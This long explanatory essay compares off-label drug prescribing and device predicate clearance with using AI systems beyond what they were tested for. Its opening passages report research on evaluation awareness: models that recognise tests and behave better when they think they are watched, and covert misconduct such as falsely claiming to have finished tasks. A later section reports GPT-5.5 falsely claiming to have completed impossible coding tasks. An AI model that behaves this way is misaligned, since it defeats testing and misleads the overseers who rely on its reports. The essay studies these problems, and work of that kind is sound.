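In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study with OpenAI on covert behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers could read the reasoning that the models wrote out before acting, and some of it included statements that the situation looked like a test. OpenAI later reported that during one stage of training for its o3 model, the share of conduct tests with such statements rose from 2% to 20.6%, while the share stayed at zero in tests of ability. That is fairly good news for benchmarks, although more general reasoning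 about how the work would be graded increased in both kinds of test.

To find out whether recognising a test affected what the models did, the researchers edited the models' reasoning. Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo's work, says that covert behaviour became more common when they removed statements about being tested, and less common when they inserted such statements from other runs. Recognising a test therefore seems to cause some of the good behaviour that testers see, but it is clearly not the only influence. In many of OpenAI's conduct tests, misaligned actions became more common during training or stayed about as common, even though the model often reasoned about grading or oversight.

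Test results can be misleading if an AI system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a system breaks its instructions in 10% of the situations it treats as real and 1% of those it treats as tests. It recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real situations for tests. Testers would measure a rate of 2.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%), while the rate in real use would be 9.1% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1%). A larger test of the same kind would measure the 2.8% more precisely but would not bring it closer to 9.1%.

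Newer models don't all mention tests more often. Forkast reports that Apollo found such statements in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. But a model can stop mentioning tests without becoming worse at recognising them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six openly available models and found in each a signal that distinguished test questions from real conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses in a test of honesty contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which ones did. Some of that signal may reflect question style rather than recognition of tests, because benchmark questions are usually neater than real ones.

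*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models directly which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's other models. These figures measure how well models can identify tests when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or act differently as a result. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may differ from what any company's users type.

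Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. In a forum post, Ivanov identifies the evaluator as Apollo and the model as Claude Opus 4.6.

Unlike a drug, an AI system may recognise that it is being tested. In drug trials, patients' and doctors' expectations affect what they report, so the arrhythmia trial hid from both who was taking a placebo. The equivalent for an AI system would be a test that it can't distinguish from real use. Hobbhahn says that Apollo now has to spend part of its time making tests believable. He also worries that attempts to stop systems recognising tests may only make that recognition less visible.

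### Which inferences the evidence supports

High scores on many benchmarks are good evidence that a model will do better at a new task than one that scored much lower. The hospital can use these scores to decide which models to try for prescription checking, but not to predict how many dangerous combinations a model will catch. A small test of the task itself is better for that. If a model catches 80 of 100 dangerous combinations taken from the hospital's records, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way. The earlier prediction from a benchmark, with its typical error of 10 points, would have a margin of about 20.

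Success in a test of ability is stronger evidence than failure. Astra's 99.9% shows that it can solve the games with the right harness, so relying on its 62.7% to rule out a dangerous ability would have been a mistake. A hospital that wants to know whether a tool is good enough faces the opposite risk, because the tool may do worse in the hospital's own software than it did in its maker's.

Tests of an AI model's ability reveal almost nothing about how it will behave. If a model behaves badly on one task, that is a reason to check its behaviour on others, because the same training may have changed both. Good behaviour on one task is weaker evidence about the rest, since a model can behave well on most questions and badly on a few kinds that the testers didn't ask.

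A model's good behaviour in a test is evidence about real use only to the extent that it would have behaved the same way if it had taken the situation to be real. Records of real use avoid much of this problem. When OpenAI reviewed a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, it confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in only about 0.03% of the model's turns. But a hospital can collect such records only after it starts using the system, which is a serious drawback if the system can act without a person's approval.

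## The argument from drugs and devices to AI

The history of off-label prescribing and predicate clearance suggests an argument about AI:

1. Evidence that a product works for one use supports only uses that are similar in relevant ways.
2. Once a product is on sale, people can extend its use cheaply, and nobody has to pay for new evidence.
3. Uses therefore outrun the evidence, and some of them do harm.
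4. Companies sell AI systems, and people use them, under the same conditions.

If these premises are true, people will use AI for many things that nobody has validated, unless someone is required to supply evidence for those uses. This prediction leaves open whether the untested uses will do more harm than good, which is the main point in dispute between critics and defenders of off-label prescribing.

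### When two uses are similar enough

Comanor and Needleman (2016) state the first premise very strictly in *The Law, Economics, and Medicine of Off-Label Prescribing*, writing that a clinical trial's results apply only to the population from which the researchers drew their patients. Taken literally, this would rule out most of medicine, because doctors treat people in other cities and later years than those of the trial.

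The word "relevant" avoids that problem, but if two uses count as relevantly similar whenever the evidence carries over, the premise is true by definition. It then wouldn't help a doctor considering Exemplin for back pain work out whether the depression trials support that use.

The premise becomes useful when doctors have to state in advance which similarity matters, so that others can check it. Eye doctors could do this with bevacizumab because it acts on the same protein in the eye as in tumours. Comanor and Needleman point out that doctors often rely on such knowledge of how a drug works, whereas trials rely mainly on statistics. Factor VIIa also had a plausible mechanism and its results were still disappointing, but its supporters had at least made a claim that a trial could refute.

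Some extensions succeed without any similarity that doctors could have named. *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing* (Tabarrok, 2000) gives the example of propranolol, which FDA first approved for abnormal heart rhythms. Doctors discovered that it prevents migraine when they gave it to heart patients who also had migraines. The example is consistent with the premise, which is about evidence, because trials in heart patients gave no reason to expect an effect on migraine and the evidence for it came from people who had migraines.

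The premise is somewhat weaker for AI. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so success at one task is some evidence about the rest. But developers can rarely say what two tasks have in common that makes a model good at both, so they can't tell which other tasks are similar enough for that evidence to apply.

### Who would pay for new evidence

Medicine has informal checks on off-label use, which may seem to contradict the claim that nobody has to pay for new evidence. According to Comanor and Needleman, the editors of drug compendia (reference works on medicines) assess the evidence for off-label uses, professional associations publish guidelines, and insurers consult the compendia when they decide what to cover. Tabarrok describes a New Mexico law that stopped managed care plans from refusing to pay for a drug because its use was off-label, if a standard compendium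 recognised the drug as safe and effective. A company that wants insurers to pay therefore has a reason to produce some evidence.

The compendia can also be quick. Tabarrok cites a study in which a leading compendium recognised new uses an average of two and a half years before FDA approved them, which is a real advantage for patients. But the average seems to cover only uses that FDA eventually approved, so it can't show how many of the other listed uses would have failed a trial.

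The bigger weakness of these checks is that an editor can assess only studies that somebody has run. She can leave trazodone for insomnia out of her compendium, but she can't make anyone pay for a large trial of it, and insurers have little reason to insist on one for such a cheap drug. In *Rooting Out Institutional Corruption to Manage Inappropriate Off-Label Drug Use*, Rodwin concludes that off-label use typically lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness, and blames perverse incentives for drug companies and flawed oversight by doctors. So the premise holds if it means that nobody is obliged to pay for trials, though some people have reasons to.

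FDA's process gives companies little encouragement to seek approval for new uses of existing drugs. According to Tabarrok, the agency approved the antiviral acyclovir in 9.6 months but took nearly seven years to add shingles to its approved uses. Few companies would wait that long for permission to advertise a use that doctors have already adopted.

### The case that off-label use does more good than harm

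Tabarrok, an economist, agrees that doctors prescribe well beyond what the FDA has approved, and thinks patients are better off as a result. He treats off-label prescribing as a kind of natural experiment that suggests what medicine would be like if the FDA did not require proof that drugs work. He concludes that the net benefits of off-label prescribing "appear to be large".

Tabarrok's best example of off-label prescribing is the treatment of stomach ulcers. For almost a century doctors blamed ulcers on diet and stress. In 1982 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found a bacterium in the stomachs of people with ulcers, and researchers later accepted that it causes most of them. Doctors could then cure the disease with common antibiotics such as amoxicillin. When Tabarrok wrote in 2000, they had issued hundreds of thousands of these prescriptions, all of them off-label.

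Propranolol may have saved even more people. In the 1970s the FDA had not approved two related drugs, practolol and alprenolol, although large studies suggested that they could cut deaths among heart attack patients by 40%. American doctors couldn't prescribe either drug, but they could prescribe propranolol off-label because the FDA had already approved it for something else. Tabarrok believes that this saved many thousands of lives.

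FDA officials blamed off-label prescribing for the deaths from encainide and flecainide, but he argues that it played only a minor part, since few doctors gave the drugs to patients without symptoms. That is possible, because the labels then covered some milder arrhythmias. But his argument doesn't remove the problem, because on-label use had also gone beyond the evidence.

Fen-phen is a harder case for Tabarrok. Doctors in the 1990s combined two appetite suppressants, fenfluramine and phentermine, which FDA had approved separately for short-term use. In July 1997 the Mayo Clinic reported 24 cases of heart-valve disease in women taking the combination, and fenfluramine left the market that September. Tabarrok replies that FDA can't test every combination of drugs and that most combinations are safe. He is right that there are too many to test, since 1,000 drugs can form 499,500 pairs. But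 somebody could have tested the few pairs that became popular, including fen-phen.

His examples of success are also a selected group, since most off-label uses remain untested. Every drug in his natural experiment had already passed FDA's tests for some other use, including safety tests. Off-label prescribing therefore shows what happens when doctors put tested drugs to new uses, which is quite different from selling drugs without having to prove their benefits.

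Klein and Tabarrok (2008), in *Do Off-Label Drug Practices Argue against FDA Efficacy Requirements?*, ask whether doctors who accept off-label use but want efficacy tests for new drugs are simply biased towards the status quo. Rosoff and Coleman (2011), in *The Case for Legal Regulation of Physicians' Off-Label Prescribing*, instead want the law to control what doctors prescribe off-label. *Evidence and Extrapolation* takes a position in between and compares off-label use to a new employee's probation, which is worthwhile if the employer learns from it.

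Which side is right depends partly on how long a test takes. Suppose ten new uses of old drugs would each save 1,000 lives a year and two others would each kill 2,000 people a year. If doctors can start at once and need five years to notice the two harmful uses, 20,000 people die (2 × 2,000 × 5). If everyone has to wait two years for trials that identify the harmful uses, 20,000 people die because they can't get the ten good ones (10 × 1,000 × 2), so the two policies are equally bad. If doctors noticed the harm within a year, it would be much better to let them start at once. If the trials took only a week, about 190 people would die during the wait, and testing first would be much better.

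So some extended uses do harm, but that alone doesn't justify a ban. Tabarrok's case is strongest where doctors can quickly see that a use is failing and stop it, and where good tests are slow.

### What drug regulation takes for granted

Medicine may be a poor guide to AI because drugs reach patients through institutions that AI largely lacks. Under FDA-style approval, a company must test its product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine the institutions behind drug approval to judge whether a similar system would suit frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. They argue that approval works for drugs under conditions that frontier AI does not yet meet.

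One condition is that the product stays the same. FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. AI developers and their customers can retrain a model or connect it to other software, so a report of harm from one version may not apply to the next. It is also unclear how much they can change a model before it counts as a new product.

Regulators also know roughly which harms a drug might cause. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have standard ways to measure liver damage and know from long experience what it leads to. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for frontier AI, and some of the possible harms have never happened. Testers can try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour, but they tend to try what they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran before the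 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Drug testing is also hard to hide. A company needs the FDA's permission to study a new drug in people, and the hospitals and statisticians involved know about the trial. An AI company can test a model in private and say nothing if the model does badly. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where American government agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners.

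Finally, professionals control how patients use drugs, but anyone can ask a chatbot about chest pain. A patient usually needs a doctor to prescribe a drug and an insurer to pay for it, and she can sue a careless doctor.

Carpenter and Ezell ask whether FDA's system should be copied for AI, and these differences are good reasons not to do so without major changes. But the differences don't make AI less likely to be used beyond what it was tested for. In medicine, each of these conditions either limits untested use or helps someone notice when it goes wrong, and about a fifth of American prescriptions were still off-label. Because AI lacks these conditions, its use should go further beyond what was tested.

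AI companies also have less to lose by breaking the law. A drug company wants to keep the FDA's good opinion because it will need approval for its next product, which will probably be more profitable than its old ones. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that AI companies have no similar motive to obey the law, because rich technology companies often treat fines as part of their budget.

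Carpenter and Ezell don't think these obstacles are permanent. A 1906 law let the American government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not keep most of them from reaching the market, and the modern system took decades to develop. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites their work and still recommends that governments seriously consider approval for frontier AI. But even a legal duty to produce evidence doesn't guarantee that the evidence will be produced. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later they had fulfilled 26 of the commitments (31%).

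### Quick tests and shared errors

AI's biggest advantage over drugs and devices is that many of its tests are quick and cheap. A trial of trazodone for insomnia might take years, while a hospital could check its X-ray software on old images in an afternoon without risk to any patient. This weakens the case for letting people use AI freely beyond what it was tested for, since Tabarrok's argument relies on the lives lost while patients wait for trials, and almost nobody would suffer from an afternoon's delay.

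But a quick test usually measures the system's answers, which can reveal little about what people do with them, as the Oxford study showed. People may also fail to run a test even when it is easy. Most of the hospitals that installed Epic's sepsis model didn't check it, although they already had the patient records they needed to do so.

Frequent updates are a disadvantage. If a developer changes its model every month and a proper study with real users takes six months, the model will have changed six times by the time the results come out. The study may still be useful if the changes were small, but someone would have to check that they were, as with a chain of predicates.

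Copies of an AI system also make many of the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have a 1% chance of misreading a certain kind of scan, and their errors are independent. If each reads one such scan, about 10 will get it wrong, and almost never more than 20. Now suppose they all rely on one model, which has a 1% chance of a flaw that makes it misread every such scan. The expected number of errors is still 10, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000, and a second opinion from another copy of the model would not help.

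Real copies are less uniform than this, because chatbots can answer the same question in different ways. A clear benefit of sharing a model is that the developer can correct a known flaw in every copy at once, whereas surgeons had to replace DePuy's hips one patient at a time. Whether identical copies are safer than independent doctors depends on whether someone finds the flaw early.

### A tax adviser decides how to spend a flood budget

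So far, people have usually been free to ignore what an AI system says. A system has authority when its decisions take effect without anyone approving each one. People may give a system authority because it has done well as an adviser, and this extends its use even if the system stays the same.

Suppose a city tests an AI tax adviser on 10,000 cases that the tax office has already settled, and it gets 9,950 right. The city can be confident that the adviser's accuracy on such cases is within about 0.14 percentage points of 99.5%. After a flood, the mayor, impressed by this record, lets the adviser decide how to divide $200 million among temporary housing, hospital repairs and stronger flood walls.

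The mayor can learn very little about this decision from the tax cases. They show that the adviser has useful skills, such as reading long documents, following rules and adding correctly. But each tax case had a right answer under tax law, and no law determines how many families should stay in temporary housing so that the city can build a higher wall. Testing the adviser on a million tax cases would make the 99.5% figure more precise but no more relevant. The premise that evidence supports only similar uses is therefore much stronger here than it was for two benchmarks.

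Extending the adviser's use is as easy as before, since the city already pays for it and someone only has to type a new request, but new evidence has become almost impossible to get. To be 95% confident that the adviser makes a disastrous choice in fewer than 5% of emergencies, the city would have to watch it handle 59 emergencies in a row without a disaster. At one emergency a year, this would take 59 years, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then.

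Mistakes would also be harder to notice and correct. If the adviser gets someone's tax wrong, they can complain and the tax office can refund them. If it spends too little on the flood wall, nobody may find out until the next big flood, perhaps twenty years later. Even then, people will disagree about whether it chose badly, because nobody can see what a different budget would have done. By that point the city can't recover the money or bring back anyone who drowned. Tabarrok's defence of untested uses is weak here because it works best when people can see a failure and stop. The same mistake could also affect many cities at once, since fifty cities using the same adviser may all build their walls too low.

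The mayor could fairly object that nobody has tested her on 59 floods either, and it would be unreasonable to ask the adviser for proof that no human official could supply. But voters can remove a mayor, and other cities have mayors who make different mistakes. People also know much more about how officials go wrong, for example by favouring districts that vote for them, than about how an AI adviser would go wrong in its first flood.

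### Trusting work that is hard to check

Researchers face a similar problem when they consider letting AI systems do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes between judging a piece of work by examining it directly and judging it by how it was produced. A physicist might check the equations in a string theory textbook, while a layman could only ask whether its authors are respected and whether other physicists reviewed it.

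Most judgements combine the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same details would prove nothing. The mayor could make the mistake of trusting the adviser's flood plan for its detail and consistency. Forty clear and consistent pages from a city engineer are evidence that she has thought hard about the problem, but a language model can produce forty such pages whether or not the plan is good.

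Carlsmith also distinguishes kinds of work by how people can check them. In some fields people can watch a number improve, in sciences such as biology they can run experiments, and in mathematics they can check proofs. In philosophy and some political debates they can do little except think and argue, and they often still disagree. The tax cases are close to the first kind, while much of the flood budget is a political question.

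He is still cautiously optimistic about AI research. He would begin with work that people can check by experiment, which AI systems could do quickly because the experiments run on computers. Researchers could then use the results to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, they could train a system on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still mark, which would give some evidence of how it does on problems too hard to mark. The city could do something similar by giving the adviser records of floods that happened after its training ended and asking it to predict the damage. But this would test only the adviser's forecasts, not its choices between housing and walls.

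Carlsmith accepts that this method fails if a system deliberately behaves well on the problems that people can mark. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that it could fail even without deceit on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly. If developers train a system to win reviewers' approval on such tasks, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. The paper also cites company tests in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. The testers could catch those lies because they knew that the tasks were impossible, whereas the mayor wouldn't know whether $200 million was enough to protect the city.

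Combining many pieces of research may not help as much as it seems to. Suppose ten copies of the adviser each report that the flood wall is high enough, and each report has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, all ten would be wrong about once in ten million times. But if every report relies on the same rainfall forecast, and that forecast has a 20% chance of being wrong, there is a 20% chance that all ten are wrong together. Bowkis and colleagues fear that researchers could wrongly treat errors as independent when they use many AI-written papers to decide whether a new system is safe.

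Readers who discussed *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong argued that a person can usually check an AI system's claim that a plan has left something out, but can't check its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that other sciences have the same problem and that companies will have strong commercial reasons to solve it. This is somewhat reassuring, but companies learn fastest from failures they can survive, and *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that researchers can't safely build a superintelligence to test whether a method controls it.

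Carlsmith agrees with his critics that a mistake in safety research could do much more harm than one in most other fields, and Bowkis and colleagues, like him, want to study how well systems carry skills from easy tasks to hard ones. They disagree mainly about how much we can infer from success on the easier tasks. The flood example gives the critics some support, because no number of tax cases or past floods would test the adviser on the choice that matters most. It would be safer for the mayor to ask the adviser for a plan and then decide herself. But if she accepts every plan without changes, the adviser has authority in practice, whatever the city's rules are.

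## Ways of making new uses earn their own evidence

Once a product is on sale, nobody has to pay for evidence about its new uses. Regulators have tried to change this by paying companies to run trials, barring sales without a trial, and recording what happens to patients afterwards. Some of these remedies already have counterparts for AI.

### Paying for trials in children, and requiring them

Two American laws get drugs tested in children, one through a reward and the other through a requirement, according to FDA slides comparing them. Under the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act, a company that runs the paediatric studies FDA requests gets six more months of protection from generic competition. The company can decline, and FDA can request studies of uses that are not on the label. The Pediatric Research Equity Act requires a company to study its drug in children without a reward, but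 only for the use that FDA is approving.

The reward would solve the problem Exemplin's maker had with back pain, where the risk of a failed trial outweighed the gain from a successful one. A company earns the six extra months without generics for running the paediatric studies properly, whatever they find, and the protection covers all of the drug's sales. If Exemplin sold $400 million a year, those months could protect up to $200 million in sales. The company would run a $19 million trial for that, even if it expected the drug to fail.

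The law offers this reward only for trials in children. A company that wins approval for a new adult use gets three years of exclusivity for that use alone. If a depression drug gained approval for back pain, for example, pharmacists could still fill back-pain prescriptions with generic tablets labelled for depression.

Patients and insurers pay for the reward through six more months of high prices, even when the drug is prescribed to adults. The size of the reward depends on the drug's sales, not on how much children need it. For a drug that sells $20 million a year, six more months of protection are worth at most $10 million in sales, which may not cover a trial. A drug that is already generic has no protection to extend, so the law has the US National Institutes of Health fund some studies of such drugs in children.

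The duty to study children arises when a company applies for approval of something new, such as an active ingredient, an indication or a way of taking the drug. Off-label prescribing does not trigger it. If Exemplin's maker never applies for approval of the drug for back pain, it will never be required to study that use in children, however many of them take it for back pain.

The two laws have added a great deal of paediatric information to drug labels. FDA counted 76 drugs and biological products that gained such information in 2024 alone. Not all of these changes were approvals. FDA's *Pediatric Labeling Changes* lists some that give doses for children and others that advise against using the drug in certain children, advice that also helps a doctor who might have prescribed it.

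Study results often reach drug labels late. Among one group of drugs whose required studies were due by the end of 2024, only a little over half had the results on their labels. A paediatric approval took nearly six years on average to reach the label, and a finding that the drug was not safe or beneficial in children took more than eight. The negative findings should arrive sooner, because doctors can do more harm while they wait for them. The FDA publishes the letters it sends to companies that miss their deadlines, and the trade site Pharma Now reports that the table of letters has 195 entries.

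A company can also avoid the duty lawfully, because drugs for rare diseases are exempt, apart from some cancer drugs. Brennan (2019), in *FDA to Congress*, reports that FDA found 36% of the labels for rare-disease uses relevant to children needed more paediatric information.

For AI, the closest equivalent to the duty is Article 25 of the EU AI Act, which makes whoever gives a system a new high-risk purpose responsible for the evidence. The reward would be hard to copy because AI companies don't rely on a patent that expires on a known date. But a public body could pay for the tests, as the US National Eye Institute did for bevacizumab. Some tests would be cheap. Paying the 1,298 participants in the Oxford chatbot study £2.25 each cost about £2,900, not counting the researchers' and doctors' time.

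### Saying in advance what can be borrowed

Repeating every test in each new group would waste money and, when the new group is children, expose them to unnecessary trials. In 2024 the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, adopted guideline E11A on how to use adult data in children. Under the guideline, a company first compares the disease, the way the drug acts and the response to treatment in adults and children. It then plans studies to settle what remains uncertain.

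E11A treats similarity as a matter of degree. If the adult evidence is strong and the groups are very similar, the company may only have to find the dose that gives children the same blood level of the drug as adults. If there is more doubt, it may need a small trial that it analyses together with the adult data, or a full trial in children.

For example, FDA concluded that drugs for partial-onset seizures, a common form of epilepsy, can be expected to work in older children if they work in adults. Companies therefore need to supply only dosing and safety data. A company that wanted to sell Exemplin for depressed children would have a weaker case for relying on adult results. Children and adults share the diagnosis, but most trials of the newer antidepressants in children did not confirm a benefit, so matching the blood level seen in adults would not establish that the drug works in children.

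FDA has proposed similar rules for gene-editing treatments tailored to a patient's own mutation. Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026) describes an October 2026 draft under which a company would define in advance how far new versions of a treatment may differ from those it has tested. For a version within these limits, the company could usually rely on the existing clinical evidence if the version passed specified laboratory tests. If the laboratory results did not reliably predict how patients would do, FDA would expect clinical data for that version.

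A hospital could write a plan of this kind for the pneumonia software it wants to use on children. The hospital can assume that the software will open the image files and display its results as before. It has to test the software's accuracy on children's X-rays, separately for infants and older children because the thymus shrinks with age. It should also check whether the doctors on the night shift respond sensibly to the results.

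The company or hospital pays for these tests but saves the cost of the ones it can skip. A new test is required when the two uses differ in a way the plan identifies as important, so the easiest way to evade the method is to describe the uses so broadly that no difference seems to matter. This risk is greater with AI, because developers can rarely say which similarities matter. A hospital should therefore borrow less evidence from the earlier use than a drug company would, and it can afford to run more tests because they are cheap.

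### Choosing a better predicate

For devices, FDA tried to improve the comparison with the predicate. Its draft *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) asks companies to choose more carefully among possible predicates. They should prefer a device that FDA cleared using well-established test methods and that still performs safely in ordinary use. They should avoid devices that have unresolved safety problems or were recalled because of their design. For example, if battery failures in an infusion pump have often injured its operators, the maker of a new pump should look for another predicate.

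FDA had earlier considered publicising devices whose predicates were more than ten years old. It dropped the idea after commenters pointed out that an old implant may have a long record of safe use. This fits the finding that devices with older predicates had fewer recalls. FDA added that a newer predicate may be better for software, because it is more likely to have modern security features.

FDA's draft guidance does not change the law and is not binding. In the FDA webinar *CDRH's New Draft Guidances to Continue to Modernize the 510(k) Program* (2023), officials discussed a bone-measuring device whose only possible predicate had been through a design-related recall. The company could still cite that predicate, but it would have to explain the choice in the public summary and describe how its tests dealt with the fault behind the recall.

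FDA has not finished the guidance. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts it on the "Under Construction" list, along with two related drafts on implants and clinical data. FDA says it intends to develop the documents on this list as resources permit, after those on two higher-priority lists. The agency aims to act on 80% of its drafts within three years of the end of public comment, which for this draft would be by December 2026.

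The draft would not prevent much predicate creep even if companies followed it. None of its four practices involves comparing a device with the first one in the chain. The maker of Transpara could still have cited a fracture detector, because the draft covers the predicate's quality and not what it detects. The companion draft on clinical data is more relevant because it lists use on a different part of the body among the reasons a company may need such data. In FDA's example, laboratory tests may be enough if the new location is less risky than the old one, but a riskier and more complex procedure may need evidence from patients.

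The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, sets firmer limits. A company can rely on another device's clinical data only if the two devices are equivalent in their technical, biological and clinical characteristics. Clinical equivalence requires the same condition or purpose, the same site in the body and a similar population, so a company could not use data on hernia mesh in the abdomen to support mesh for the vagina.

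For implants and high-risk devices, a company that relies on a competitor's device must also have a contract giving it continuing access to the competitor's technical files. Few companies would want to help a rival, so a company without such a contract generally has to run its own clinical study. Some familiar products, such as sutures, are exempt. Modified versions of a company's own device are also exempt, which leaves room for drift within one company's products.

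The European rules include software algorithms among the technical characteristics that have to be similar. Similarity would be hard to show for two AI tools from different companies, because neither company may know which patterns its own tool relies on. The manufacturer pays for the extra evidence, and patients may wait longer for a device, or never get it if the company decides a European study isn't worth the cost.

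The US FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification* (2026) lists moderate-risk devices that the agency plans to exempt from 510(k) review, and so from comparison with an earlier device. But the agency refused a petition to exempt some software that helps radiologists detect disease, according to *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

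### Moving hips and mesh to premarket approval

FDA can also stop clearing a whole type of device by comparison with earlier devices. It did this for metal-on-metal total hips in an order that took effect in May 2016, almost six years after DePuy recalled the ASR. Every manufacturer had to stop selling them, and none has won approval since.

Vaginal mesh followed a similar course. In January 2016 FDA moved mesh for repairing prolapse through the vagina into the high-risk class and gave manufacturers until July 2018 to apply for approval. In April 2019 it ordered the last two companies to stop selling their products because they had not shown reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Later results suggested that, after three years, women treated with mesh did about as well as women whose surgery used only their own tissue. FDA kept its position because mesh carried added risks, such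 as erosion.

FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* reports that in 2011 the agency also ordered all five manufacturers then selling metal-on-metal total hips in the United States to study patients who had their implants and to examine implants that surgeons had removed. The manufacturers submitted results for more than 2,000 failed hips, which had worn more than laboratory tests predicted when FDA cleared them. The agency has since helped develop harsher tests. The old tests were therefore another misleading surrogate, and comparing a new hip with its predicate on the same machine would not have corrected the error.

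Reclassification is effective, but patients usually have to be hurt before anyone considers it. Manufacturers then pay for the trials or give up the product, as happened with hip implants and mesh. The change for mesh affected only two of the 37 groups, so a company may be able to avoid the trials by selling a similar device for a use that remains in the lower class.

The FDA could treat AI devices the same way, but only after someone noticed a problem. If cancer detectors descended from fracture detectors were found to miss tumours, for example, the agency could require each manufacturer to prove its own detector's accuracy in patients.

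### Registries and what they catch

Registries are useful because they count successes as well as failures. Suppose doctors report 25 repeat operations on a new hip implant within a year. That may be an excellent result if surgeons have implanted 10,000. But if a registry shows that they have implanted only 1,000, and that 10 repeat operations would be normal for that number, the probability of seeing 25 or more by chance is less than 1 in 10,000.

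The Australian government pays for its joint replacement registry and recovers the cost from companies that sell implants. Every operation adds to the data, so no particular event is needed to trigger a new test. A company can still make problems harder to see by changing its design so often that few patients receive any one version. In 2011, the FDA helped launch an international group of orthopaedic registries, which makes it easier to pool small numbers of patients from several countries.

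But a registry can only warn people, and the FDA cleared the ASR XL a year after Australia's registry warned about the ASR.

An AI registry could record which version of a tool a hospital used, the tool's output, and what the patient turned out to have. If the hospitals that installed Epic's sepsis model had pooled such records, they could probably have discovered within months that the model was missing many cases.

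A registry would be harder to build for a general chatbot. OpenAI has the conversation with the woman who asked about her chest pain, but it probably doesn't know whether she had a heart attack. Google's SymptomAI researchers asked users later what a clinician had told them. A company could do the same with a sample of consenting users, though people who died or became very ill would be the least likely to answer.

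### Agreeing on changes before they happen

Companies update AI software much more often than they redesign hip implants. A predetermined change control plan sets out in advance which changes a company may make to an AI device and how it will check them. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that once FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each. FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

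Suppose the maker of the pneumonia software expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan allows it to retrain the software on adult X-rays from these scanners twice a year. Before each release, the company must test the new version on 2,000 X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data. If the new version is at least as accurate as the one FDA originally cleared, the company can release it. If the company also teaches the software to find collapsed lungs, it needs a new submission because the plan doesn't cover that change.

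FDA might or might not allow such a plan to cover adding children. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance for AI-Enabled Device Software* (2024) notes that FDA's draft guidance ruled out changes to a device's indications, but that under the final version FDA may consider some of them. The company could therefore ask FDA to authorise a plan for adding children that specifies the paediatric test and the pass mark in advance. The new use would then have its own evidence before any doctor relied on it.

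This plan also prevents predicate creep, because each version has to match the original and not just the version before it.

The company both pays for and runs the tests, which gives it some room to cheat. Suppose it makes 20 retrained versions that are all slightly worse than the original, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. FDA expects companies to keep test data separate from training data, but that alone won't solve this problem if a company can keep trying. Under the guidance, a failed test should block a change only if the failure is "unresolvable", and a company may be able to argue that the cause had nothing to do with the plan.

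King & Spalding, a law firm that advises device makers, worries instead that FDA's demand for a check of the whole device after every change could make it very hard to sell software that learns continuously from its patients. That is a real drawback, but it is difficult to see how else a doctor could know that evidence gathered before a change still applies.

These plans cover changes the manufacturer makes. If a doctor runs the adult version on a two-year-old's X-ray, the software hasn't changed, so the plan requires nothing.

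### Examining a chatbot like a trainee doctor

A change control plan works best for a device whose tasks can be listed, but medical devices that use generative AI can receive almost any question. In an August 2026 discussion paper, FDA (2026) proposed evaluating these devices partly the way medical schools and hospitals evaluate doctors.

Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, explains that the device would first be tested on its clinical knowledge, safety, communication and ability to handle new situations, and would then need clinical confirmation under realistic conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists several ways to get that confirmation. The cheapest is to run the device on old patient records. The company could also run it alongside real care without letting it influence treatment, or have it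 talk to people trained to act as patients. In some cases, the device would need a randomised trial.

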